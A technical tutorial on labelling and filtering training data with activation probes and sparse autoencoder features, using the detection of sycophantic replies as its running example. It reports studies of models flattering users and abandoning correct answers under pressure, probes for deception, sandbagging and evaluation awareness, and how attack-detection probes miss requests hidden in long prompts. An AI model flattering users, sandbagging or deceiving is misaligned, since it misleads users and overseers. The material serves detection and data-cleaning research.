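# Labelling, Grouping and Filtering Training Data with Linear Probes and Sparse Autoencoder Features

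## Why label training data from a model's activations

Labelling training data from activations is a way of sorting the text a language model learns from. A developer runs each training example through a language model, records the numbers the model computes internally (its activations) and turns them into tags such as "medical", "flattering" or "complies with a harmful request". The tags help the developer decide which examples to read, remove or rewrite before training. The techniques come from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks' internal computations represent.

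Suppose a team has 100,000 examples for fine-tuning an assistant, each a user's message with a reply. Some replies flatter the user by praising a weak essay or dropping a correct answer because the user objected. The team wants to remove these before training and keep the far larger number that are merely polite. At a minute per example, one person would need about 1,700 hours to read the set, roughly a working year.

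Keyword searches take little compute, but they are poor at finding flattery because it depends on the facts as well as the wording. "You're right", for example, is flattery only when the user is wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern search over training data for OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. The search looked for conversations in which a user corrects the model on a fact. It returned 11, or 0.004% of the dataset, and none of them showed the model giving in. Typically the user was just asking for facts that an earlier reply had left out.

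Text embeddings capture more of a text's meaning. An embedding is a vector that summarises a whole document, and documents with similar content have nearby vectors, so a clustering algorithm can group them. These groups mostly follow topic. In an Alignment Forum post, Nick and Lily (no surnames given) generated 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, and ordinary embeddings grouped them mainly by topic. A team looking for flattery would find flattering replies split between clusters such as essay feedback and medical questions.

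The third option is a language-model judge, a model that reads each example and scores it against a written rubric. A judge can handle almost any concept a person can describe. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that its output shifts with the wording of the prompt and that the cost grows with every new question. When they compared three recent models with nine others, their two judge-style pipelines used 25.3 and 27.5 million tokens, while a pipeline built on activations used 3.5 million. In a smaller comparison of two models, the judge-style pipelines used only about twice as many tokens as the activation pipeline. The saving comes mostly from reusing stored activations for the next question, whereas a judge has to read everything again. A team with one clear question and a modest dataset may well prefer the judge.

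### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector called an activation, typically a list of several thousand numbers, which the layer updates using the tokens that came before. The model that supplies the activations is called the reader model, and it can be different from the model the team intends to train.

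To read a concept off an activation, one takes the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. With the activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. Because this direction has length one, the dot product equals the activation's projection onto it, which is how far the activation extends along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that if an activation has a large projection onto the "furriness" direction, the model at that layer represents the input as strongly involving furriness.

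This only works if concepts correspond to directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every concept in a network is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, since several models place the days of the week on a circle and some represent numbers as a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers, the design behind current language models, but grants that directions approximate many human concepts well enough to be useful. Concepts with supporting evidence in the survey include sycophancy, which means flattering users and siding with them against the facts.

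The survey's more important finding for practitioners is that a direction is valid only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. The definition alone can determine how well a classifier works. In one experiment the survey describes, Nanda and colleagues tried to read the state of the board from inside a model that had learned Othello from records of moves. Classifiers for "black stone" against "white stone" were 62–75% accurate, while those for "my stone" against "your stone" were 99% accurate. A poor result for "flattering" may likewise mean that the team has chosen the wrong definition of the concept.

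Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, carried out something very close to the team's job. They took 450 prompts in which a person gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks a question with two possible answers, A or B. For each prompt they recorded the activation at the letter that agrees with the user and at the letter that does not, and then averaged the 450 differences. The prompt is the same within each pair, so its content cancels out. The agreeing letter is A in exactly half of the items, which keeps the direction from encoding a liking for A. To score a training example *x*, they averaged the activations over the assistant's tokens, subtracted the average *μ* over all the training data, and took the dot product with the direction *v*, scaled to length one:

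*s*(*x*) = (*ā*(*x*) − *μ*) · *v*

A score of zero marks the average training example, and a positive score marks one that lies further towards sycophancy on this measure.

A direction can separate two sets of examples without influencing what the model does. To test for this, Yang and colleagues added the direction to the activations while the models answered 20 new prompts, and had a judge rate the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rose from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 3B and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3 8B. In OLMo 3 7B, adding the direction barely changed the average, from 27.2 to 28.0, but subtracting it lowered the average to 16.2. Some of what the direction picks up may be warmth rather than sycophancy. The training data that scored highest on it tended to contain words like "pleased" and "glad" and to describe named individuals, while the lowest-scoring data was drier and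 more factual.

Labelling training data from a model's activations is attractive because it is fast. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) scored 1,000 examples against a concept direction in 57 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 similar examples would take about 95 minutes on the same hardware. An influence function, which uses gradients to estimate how much each training example affects the model, took 1,161 seconds to score the same 1,000 examples.

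### Two tools: probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes suit concepts that a practitioner can name in advance. The practitioner collects examples with and without the concept and fits a simple classifier to their activations. The linear probe described in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) pools the activations of all tokens into one vector and takes its dot product with a learned direction. What a probe learns depends heavily on the negative examples. The sycophancy probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had 1,368 training examples per class, and 29% of the negatives were replies that agreed with a user who was right. Without those replies, a probe that only detected agreement would have looked successful. A single name can also cover separate concepts. Blank and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic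 praise and sycophantic agreement lie along independent directions, so our team probably needs two probes instead of the one it had planned.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts that nobody has thought to name. A model has to represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model does this with overlapping directions. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, with a strength for every token, and a language model usually writes a short name for it by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that do not. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features, of which 61,521 had names. They kept each feature's highest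 strength in a document, which gave them thousands of labels from one pass. In the training data of Tülu 3, they found maths prompts in a special format that taught the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers, a pattern that people would be unlikely to train a probe for.

SAEs are broader than probes but somewhat less accurate. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* points to growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than plain linear methods. A probe is therefore the natural starting point for detecting flattery, and an SAE is more useful for finding out what else the 100,000 examples contain.

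### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage has its own kind of data.

- **Pretraining** teaches the model to predict the next token over a very large body of text.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues on prompts with model answers, so that the model learns to respond as an assistant.
- **Preference training** uses preference pairs, each a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

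The later stages can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This reduces the computing resources needed, so repeated retraining is practical.

Researchers disagree about which training stage makes models sycophantic, and this affects where our team should look. Yang and colleagues find sycophancy largely in place by the end of SFT. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer under pressure rose from 60.5% before DPO to 63.8% after it. Blank and colleagues measured what seems to be the same behaviour in the same model and saw it rise from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with rebuttals of increasing force, while Blank and colleagues used general-knowledge multiple-choice questions with a single objection from the user. Both groups found that DPO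 slightly lowered the rate in the published versions of Tülu 3. A team should choose its test of sycophancy before it labels anything, since the choice can determine which stage appears responsible.

### From labels to a retrained model

The practitioner labels the training data by scoring every example for the concept, then checks the scores against a sample with trusted labels. They rank the examples, singly or in groups, by their likely effect on the model. They then remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain on the rest and measure the model's behaviour. To see how much of any change comes from having less data, they also do a second run with the same number of examples removed at random.

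The testing step uses four measures. Precision is the share of flagged examples that have the concept. Recall is the share of examples with the concept that the label flags. The false-positive rate is the share of examples without the concept that the label flags. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and computing it doesn't require a cut-off.

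Rosser and Lee tested the first three in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and had each method pick 6,000 to remove. Precision and recall are equal here only because the number of removals equals the number of bad examples. The last row is a calculation that applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 are bad.

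| | Language-model judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples flagged, of 6,000 | 5,837 | 4,583 |
| Harmless examples flagged, of 6,000 | 163 | 1,417 |
| Precision and recall | 97.3% | 76.4% |
| False-positive rate | 2.7% | 23.6% |
| Precision if 1% of the data were bad | about 27% | about 3% |

When the concept is rare, the judge flags far more examples wrongly than correctly, even though its false-positive rate is small. AUC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how common the concept is.

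### Containing a concept and teaching it

A good score on these measures shows that an example contains flattery, but not that training on the example makes the model flatter people. Yang and colleagues describe a high projection onto their sycophancy direction as suggestive and do not claim that it shows a cause.

In Rosser and Lee's experiment, a model trained on financial advice gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Retraining without the examples the judge flagged reduced this to zero, and retraining without those the probe flagged reduced it to 2.7%. Removing a random half of the data reduced it only to 13.9%.

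Training on data that contains a trait may also do little to teach the model that trait. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on a sample of its real SFT data and tried to stop it from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of documents did not make the phrase any rarer in the model's responses. They also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the model used bold in as many answers as before. Their best guess is that the model had learned many such habits earlier and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Kowal and colleagues are also cautious about raw scores, because an example can score high on a concept direction while closely resembling what the model already writes, so training on it changes little. Developers can also weaken a trait's effect deliberately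 with inoculation prompting, one of the methods tested in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026). They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. The training responses still contain the trait, but the instruction can account for it, and the model shows the trait less after training.

The reverse case, in which data teaches a trait that its content hardly shows, is harder for anyone who sorts data by content. In subliminal learning, a model prompted to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes comes to favour cats as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, so the effect may not carry over to other kinds of training. The sycophancy result of Blank and colleagues comes from a real training pipeline. They traced most of the increase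 in OLMo 3's sycophancy to preference pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model is far more sycophantic in conversation, but this hardly shows in the responses. Across the full preference dataset, a judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of accepted and 6.4% of rejected responses. Training on the pairs from these two models gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the accepted and rejected responses and trained again, the rate was 0.6%, even though a label that scores each response by itself would be identical in both runs.

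## Labelling examples with a probe

To label 100,000 replies for flattery, the team picks a reader model and one of its layers, collects texts with and without flattery, and stores the layer's activations on those texts. It then fits a direction to these activations and uses it to score every reply. Fitting is the quickest step, and most failures come from the choice of texts.

### Choosing a reader model and a layer

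A larger reader model may need fewer labelled examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With one to ten spam examples, the larger models usually gave better probes, although on a second set of messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes gave better probes than the 4-billion-parameter one.

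Larger models also take more compute to run. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that Llama 3.3 70B uses about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token and Llama 3.1 8B about 16 billion. Their probes use about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor, but that figure excludes computing the activations, because the monitored model does this anyway while it answers users. A team labelling an existing dataset has to run the reader model over it to get the activations. Each further probe on the same stored activations then adds only about 8,000 operations per token.

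McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training texts and testing on the remaining fifth in rotation. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, searched every layer of the same model for a different concept, whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. They built six sets of training texts and fitted a probe at each of the 80 layers for each set, 480 probes in all. The best probe, at layer 24, had an AUC of 0.829, and the second best, at layer 23, had an AUC of 0.816. They used the layer 23 probe because it generalised better to other datasets. Some probe will always score best in a search over hundreds, so the chosen probe has to be tested on data that wasn't used for the search.

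### Collecting positive and negative texts

The most direct way to get labelled examples is to have people label them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had security experts select and label attack prompts for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The experts also supplied "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. For a probe that detects flattery, warm replies to good essays would be hard negatives. Expert labelling is slow, and may produce only a handful of positive examples if the behaviour is rare.

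Synthetic texts are cheaper, but their wording tends to give away the label. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes examples, a few words were enough to tell the two apart. They therefore had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write several messages for each one, varying the tone, length, language and style. GPT-4o scored every message for stakes from 1 to 10, and they discarded the middle scores (4 to 7) and any score given with low confidence. They also trained a classifier using only which words each message contained, and used it to remove messages whose label was obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". A remaining weakness is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may reproduce GPT-4o's judgements of what counts as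 high stakes. Human annotators largely agreed with the labels, but less so on the vaguer datasets.

In a third approach, the reader model produces both sides itself. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) starts with the name of a trait and a short description. A language model turns these into pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), with one prompt asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. The reader model answers the same questions under both prompts, and a judge scores the answers so that the researchers can drop those that did not follow the prompt. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then compute the persona vector by subtracting the average for the answers without the trait from the average for the answers with it.

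As in Yang and colleagues' pairs, the shared questions largely cancel out. The method also needs no labelled data. Chen and colleagues use the vectors to screen training data. But a model instructed to flatter may write cruder flattery than a real dataset contains, and its activations may also reflect the instruction itself, which no training example includes.

### Storing and pooling the activations

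If the 100,000 replies average 500 tokens and the reader model's activations have 8,192 entries, storing them all at two bytes per entry takes about 820 gigabytes. Storing only the average activation of each reply takes 1.6 gigabytes, but rules out any method that needs activations for individual tokens. Full storage is affordable for a project of moderate size. McKenzie and colleagues kept 414 gigabytes of data and activations online for less than $10 a month.

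Pooling turns the activations *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ of an example's *n* tokens into one score. In the table, *w*, *q* and *v* are learned directions.

| Pooling | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | average of *w* · *a*ₜ over all tokens |
| Maximum | largest *w* · *a*ₜ |
| Last token | *w* · *a*ₙ |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average of *w* · *a*ₜ over any *T* tokens in a row |
| Attention | Σ *α*ₜ (*v* · *a*ₜ), with weights *α*ₜ = exp(*q* · *a*ₜ) / Σᵤ exp(*q* · *a*ᵤ) |

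Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token as well as what to look for in it. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on real conversations, it performed best overall, though only slightly better than taking the mean across tokens. Using only the last token performed consistently badly. The researchers suggest that methods using all the tokens have an advantage because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of them.

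That ranking does not hold for very long texts. Kramár and colleagues hid short attack requests in code-filled prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in the long ones, because the harmless tokens dominated the average. An attention probe missed 87.9% of attacks in the long prompts. Training that probe on long prompts reduced its misses on them to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources.

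Taking the maximum token score keeps a short relevant passage from being averaged out, but a single high-scoring harmless token can cause a false alarm. One of Kramár and colleagues' maximum-based probes missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. A compromise probe, trained only on short prompts, took attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. The mean is a sensible default for assistant replies of a few hundred tokens, while something closer to the windowed version is better for a long document with one relevant paragraph.

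### Fitting the direction

The simplest direction is the difference of means. With *μ*₊ as the average pooled activation of the positive texts and *μ*₋ as that of the negative texts,

*v* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

and the score of an example *x* is *v* · *x*. Nguyen and colleagues fitted their probes this way, and persona vectors use the same formula.

Logistic regression adjusts the direction to separate the two sets. It models the probability that an example has the concept as 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*))) and chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

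(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w* · *x*ᵢ + *b*))) + *τ*‖*w*‖²

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. The first term penalises wrong and low-confidence predictions. The second term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and *τ* sets its strength. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred texts could fit accidental features of those texts exactly.

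A small example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose each activation vector has only two entries. The first is 1 for flattering replies and −1 for others, and the second is 4 for long replies and −4 for short ones. The team has eight labelled replies, and most of the flattering ones happen to be long.

| Reply | Number | Activation | Difference of means | Logistic regression, *τ* = 0.1 | Whitened difference of means |
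|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, long | 3 | (1, 4) | 18 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Flattering, short | 1 | (1, −4) | −14 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Plain, long | 1 | (−1, 4) | 14 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Plain, short | 3 | (−1, −4) | −18 | −1.7 | −2 |

The positive mean is (1, 2) and the negative mean is (−1, −2), so the difference of means is (2, 4), which gives length twice the weight of flattery. With a cut-off of zero, this probe mislabels the short flattering reply and the long plain reply, but its AUC on the eight replies is still 0.94. On data with equal numbers of all four kinds of reply, the AUC would drop to 0.75 and half of the yes-or-no labels would be wrong.

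Logistic regression with *τ* = 0.1 gives weights of about (1.06, 0.17) and an intercept *b* of zero. This probe labels all eight replies correctly, but length still has some influence. A plain reply twice as long as any in the training set, (−1, 8), scores about 0.3, so the probe wrongly labels it flattering. Raising *τ* to 1 gives weights of about (0.19, 0.16), and the probe makes the same two mistakes as the difference of means.

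Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain why the penalty has this effect in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Length varies four times as much as flattery in the example, so a weight of 0.25 on length moves the score as far as a weight of 1 on flattery. Because the penalty squares the weights, using length incurs one sixteenth of the penalty for the same effect on the score. In general, this penalty is inversely proportional to the variance of the activations along a direction. Regularised probes therefore favour whatever varies most, which in real text is often something other than the concept.

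Holstege and colleagues propose whitening as a remedy, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. For the difference of means, this means multiplying *v* by the inverse of the covariance matrix. The matrix here has variances of 1 and 16 and a covariance of 2, so the corrected direction is (2, 0), which has no length component. The result is this clean only because the flattery entry has no noise. Holstege and colleagues also tested whitening on 1,000 simulated examples in which a misleading cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. Whitening made the classifier almost perfect on new data when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and it still helped a good deal when there were more. But plain whitening inflates meaningless directions when the number of noise dimensions is close to the number of examples, so they used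 a corrected estimate of the covariance. Most teams would need such a correction too, because few have many more labelled texts than the thousands of dimensions in an activation.

Whitening cannot make up for missing counterexamples. If the team drops the short flattering reply and the long plain one, length predicts the label perfectly in the remaining six. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, logistic regression then converges on a direction proportional to (1, 4), although flattery alone would separate the replies just as well. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove a general version of this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They consider a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, which logistic regression approaches on separable data as the penalty shrinks. If the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly, and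 a correlated feature also separates the examples closest to the boundary, the classifier will give weight to the correlated feature because doing so widens the gap. The training texts should therefore include short flattering replies and long plain ones, even if they are rare in the real data.

### Scoring the dataset and setting a threshold

The fitted direction gives every training example a score, and a threshold turns the scores into yes-or-no labels. A common choice is the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues set their threshold this way on one dataset and used it for all the others.

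Youden's J suits classes of similar size but works badly for rare concepts. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 replies are flattering, and one threshold gives a recall of 90% with a false-positive rate of 20%. Its J is 0.70, but it flags 19,800 harmless replies along with 900 flattering ones. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained had a recall of 43% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which gives a J of only 0.42. At those rates, the team would flag 430 flattering replies and 990 harmless ones, far fewer for a person to check.

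When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false-positive rate on harmless requests that resemble attacks. The first weight is so large because real attacks are rare. A team filtering data could give false positives a lower weight, since each one removes a training example instead of blocking a user.

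### When positive examples are scarce

A team building a probe for flattery may have only three or four clear cases of it but plenty of harmless replies. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether many negatives can make up for a shortage of positives. Their first task was to pick out spam in Enron emails. The second, on honesty, used MASK, a benchmark in which a model first states a fact correctly and then faces pressure to contradict it, for example from a boss who insists on the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower. They trained some probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and others on the same positives with all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

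With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, AUC barely improved.

The benefit did not clearly carry over to other data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim ran the email probes on spam text messages, extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points in the one-to-ten range. In the 50-to-150 range, AUC fell by 0.011 and recall by 5.9 points. Perhaps a probe trained on many ordinary emails gets better at recognising what is ordinary in an email, which helps little with text messages.

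They also asked GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the five strongest probes, adding 0.026 to AUC and 10.4 points to recall, about as much as finding twice as many real examples. Tripling was best on average across all 13 types of probe they tried. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance dropped, and some of the generated emails closely resembled one another. The drop was largest for probes that compare an example with the average of each class, probably because many similar texts shift that average towards them.

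These results come from fairly easy data. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the examples that the reader model itself classified correctly when asked. A team labelling its own training set has to label the confusing examples too.

### Checking for length, format and topic

Held-out texts usually share the quirks of the training set, so a probe can score well on them without having learned the intended property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for one version of this problem. They trained probes to read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can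 predict them well only by memorising words. They call the gap between the probes' accuracies on the two tasks selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scored only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task but was far better at memorising, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Using fewer training examples and stronger regularisation also improved selectivity on this task, but dropout, the usual way of constraining such networks, did not reliably help.

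A high score on a control task does not always show that the probe itself memorised the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper's explanation is that activations can contain the information a control task needs, such as which word is present.

For flattery, the more useful version shuffles labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it on probes that predict whether patching (copying an activation from one run of a model into another) will succeed. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat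 the controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Our team could shuffle its labels among replies of similar length. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels did as well as the original, length would explain the original's success.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a simpler check, which takes a few lines of code. They compared their probe for test prompts with basic baselines. The probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. The probe picked up more than length and special characters, but it also labelled maths questions from real users as test prompts when they looked like benchmark items, which suggests that it still relied partly on format.

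If the team knows which cue might mislead the probe, it can measure the probe's accuracy on examples that break the pattern. Kumar and colleagues divide this accuracy by that of a clean classifier, which is trained on data where the cue never varies. Their spuriousness score is the distance between this ratio and 1. In the two-dimensional example, the difference-of-means probe gets both pattern-breaking replies wrong and a clean classifier gets both right, so the ratio is 0 and the score is 1.

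Hand-written test cases reveal cues that nobody thought to measure. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classed a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they deleted the word "emergency". Ethical wording, as in a request for "responsible money laundering", lowered the probe's score, as did putting a harmful request after a harmless one, such as a request for a travel itinerary for Barcelona. A flattery probe should be tested the same way, on both effusive thanks to a waiter and quiet agreement with a false claim.

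### Data unlike the training texts

A probe can also pass these checks on its own dataset and fail on another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on other kinds. The figures below are AUCs for reports in an insider-trading scenario and for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

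| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the activations did contain the information, so the role-play probe had simply found the wrong direction.

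*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, but the relation between activations and correctness differed between datasets. The problem was worst for long answers.

Yoo and Skapars tried to find a better direction by restricting what the probe could use. They computed the principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. When they used labels from the new data to select among these, a probe trained on role-play needed only 8 to 15 components to perform nearly as well as one trained on the new data. A real team may not have those labels, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model judge the components. For each component, the model read the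 eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring texts, described the contrast, and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided selection on insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. The experiments cover one model and one source dataset, and a third test set was too easy to show differences between the methods.

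Another way to restrict the probe is to use persona directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds these from contrasting harmful personas and tests them on five deception and five sycophancy datasets. The directions transferred to some extent without labelled training data, and probes trained on activations projected onto the main persona components generalised better than probes trained on raw activations. Switching to SAE features is a less promising way to improve generalisation, because in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) logistic regression on raw activations did better on shifted data than an SAE-based probe.

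The most dependable remedy is to label some of the data that the probe will score. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic conversations, then continued its training on real ones from the target datasets. As few as 32 labelled conversations, half of them high-stakes, improved it noticeably. Even with 256 real conversations, a probe trained first on synthetic ones beat a probe trained on the real conversations alone. For the flattery team, 32 examples would mean finding 16 flattering replies among its own 100,000. If 1% of the replies are flattering, the team would have to read about 1,600 randomly chosen replies to find that many, so it makes sense to use the first version of the probe to select which replies to read.

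## Labelling examples with sparse autoencoder features

A flattery probe detects only flattery. To find other habits its 100,000 replies could teach, the team can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of discovery, where the answer is itself a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. In the large evaluations where SAEs lost to simpler methods, the researchers had chosen the concept beforehand, for example whether a name belongs to a basketball player. An SAE starts at a disadvantage on such tasks because its reconstruction of an activation holds less information than the activation itself. One of Peng and colleagues' two main examples of success is their own earlier work.

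### How an SAE splits up an activation

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and reconstructs the input from them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more features than the activation has entries, but only a few are allowed to be active at a time. The reasoning is that a large body of text covers many concepts, while a single sentence involves only a few.

The encoder turns an activation *a* into a list of strengths *z*, one per feature, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation *â*:

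*z* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *Dz* + *c*

Training determines the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so *â* is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its feature's strength, plus the offset *c*.

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*a* − *â*‖². Some SAEs add a penalty on the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero:

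‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths for each input. Peng and colleagues call this design common in recent work.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and the offsets are zero. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5. A top-k SAE with *k* = 1 keeps only the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces (3, 4) exactly. The first two directions could also reproduce it, with strengths 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 7*λ* instead of 5*λ*. Both designs therefore favour a single feature for a combination that occurs often in the data.

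### From a document to a set of labels

Most teams would start with an SAE that somebody else has trained. An SAE fits one layer of one model, so choosing it also fixes the reader model. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, using a public collection of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M. It has eight features for every entry in the activation, and about 121 features are active on an average token. Goodfire had removed many harmful features, which may explain why about 4,000 features have no name. A team looking for harmful training data should check which features its SAE leaves out.

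The reader model then processes each document, and the SAE computes the strength of every feature on every token. The table below shows invented strengths for four features in a short reply, treating each word as one token.

| Token | Praise for the user's work | Discussion of essays | Suggested correction | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| brilliant | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
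| essay | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| cite | 0 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| sources | 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Maximum** | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Taking each feature's maximum gives (3.1, 4.0, 2.2, 0.2) for this reply. As with probes, the maximum keeps a short passage from being averaged out, but it doesn't show whether the reply contains one compliment or twenty.

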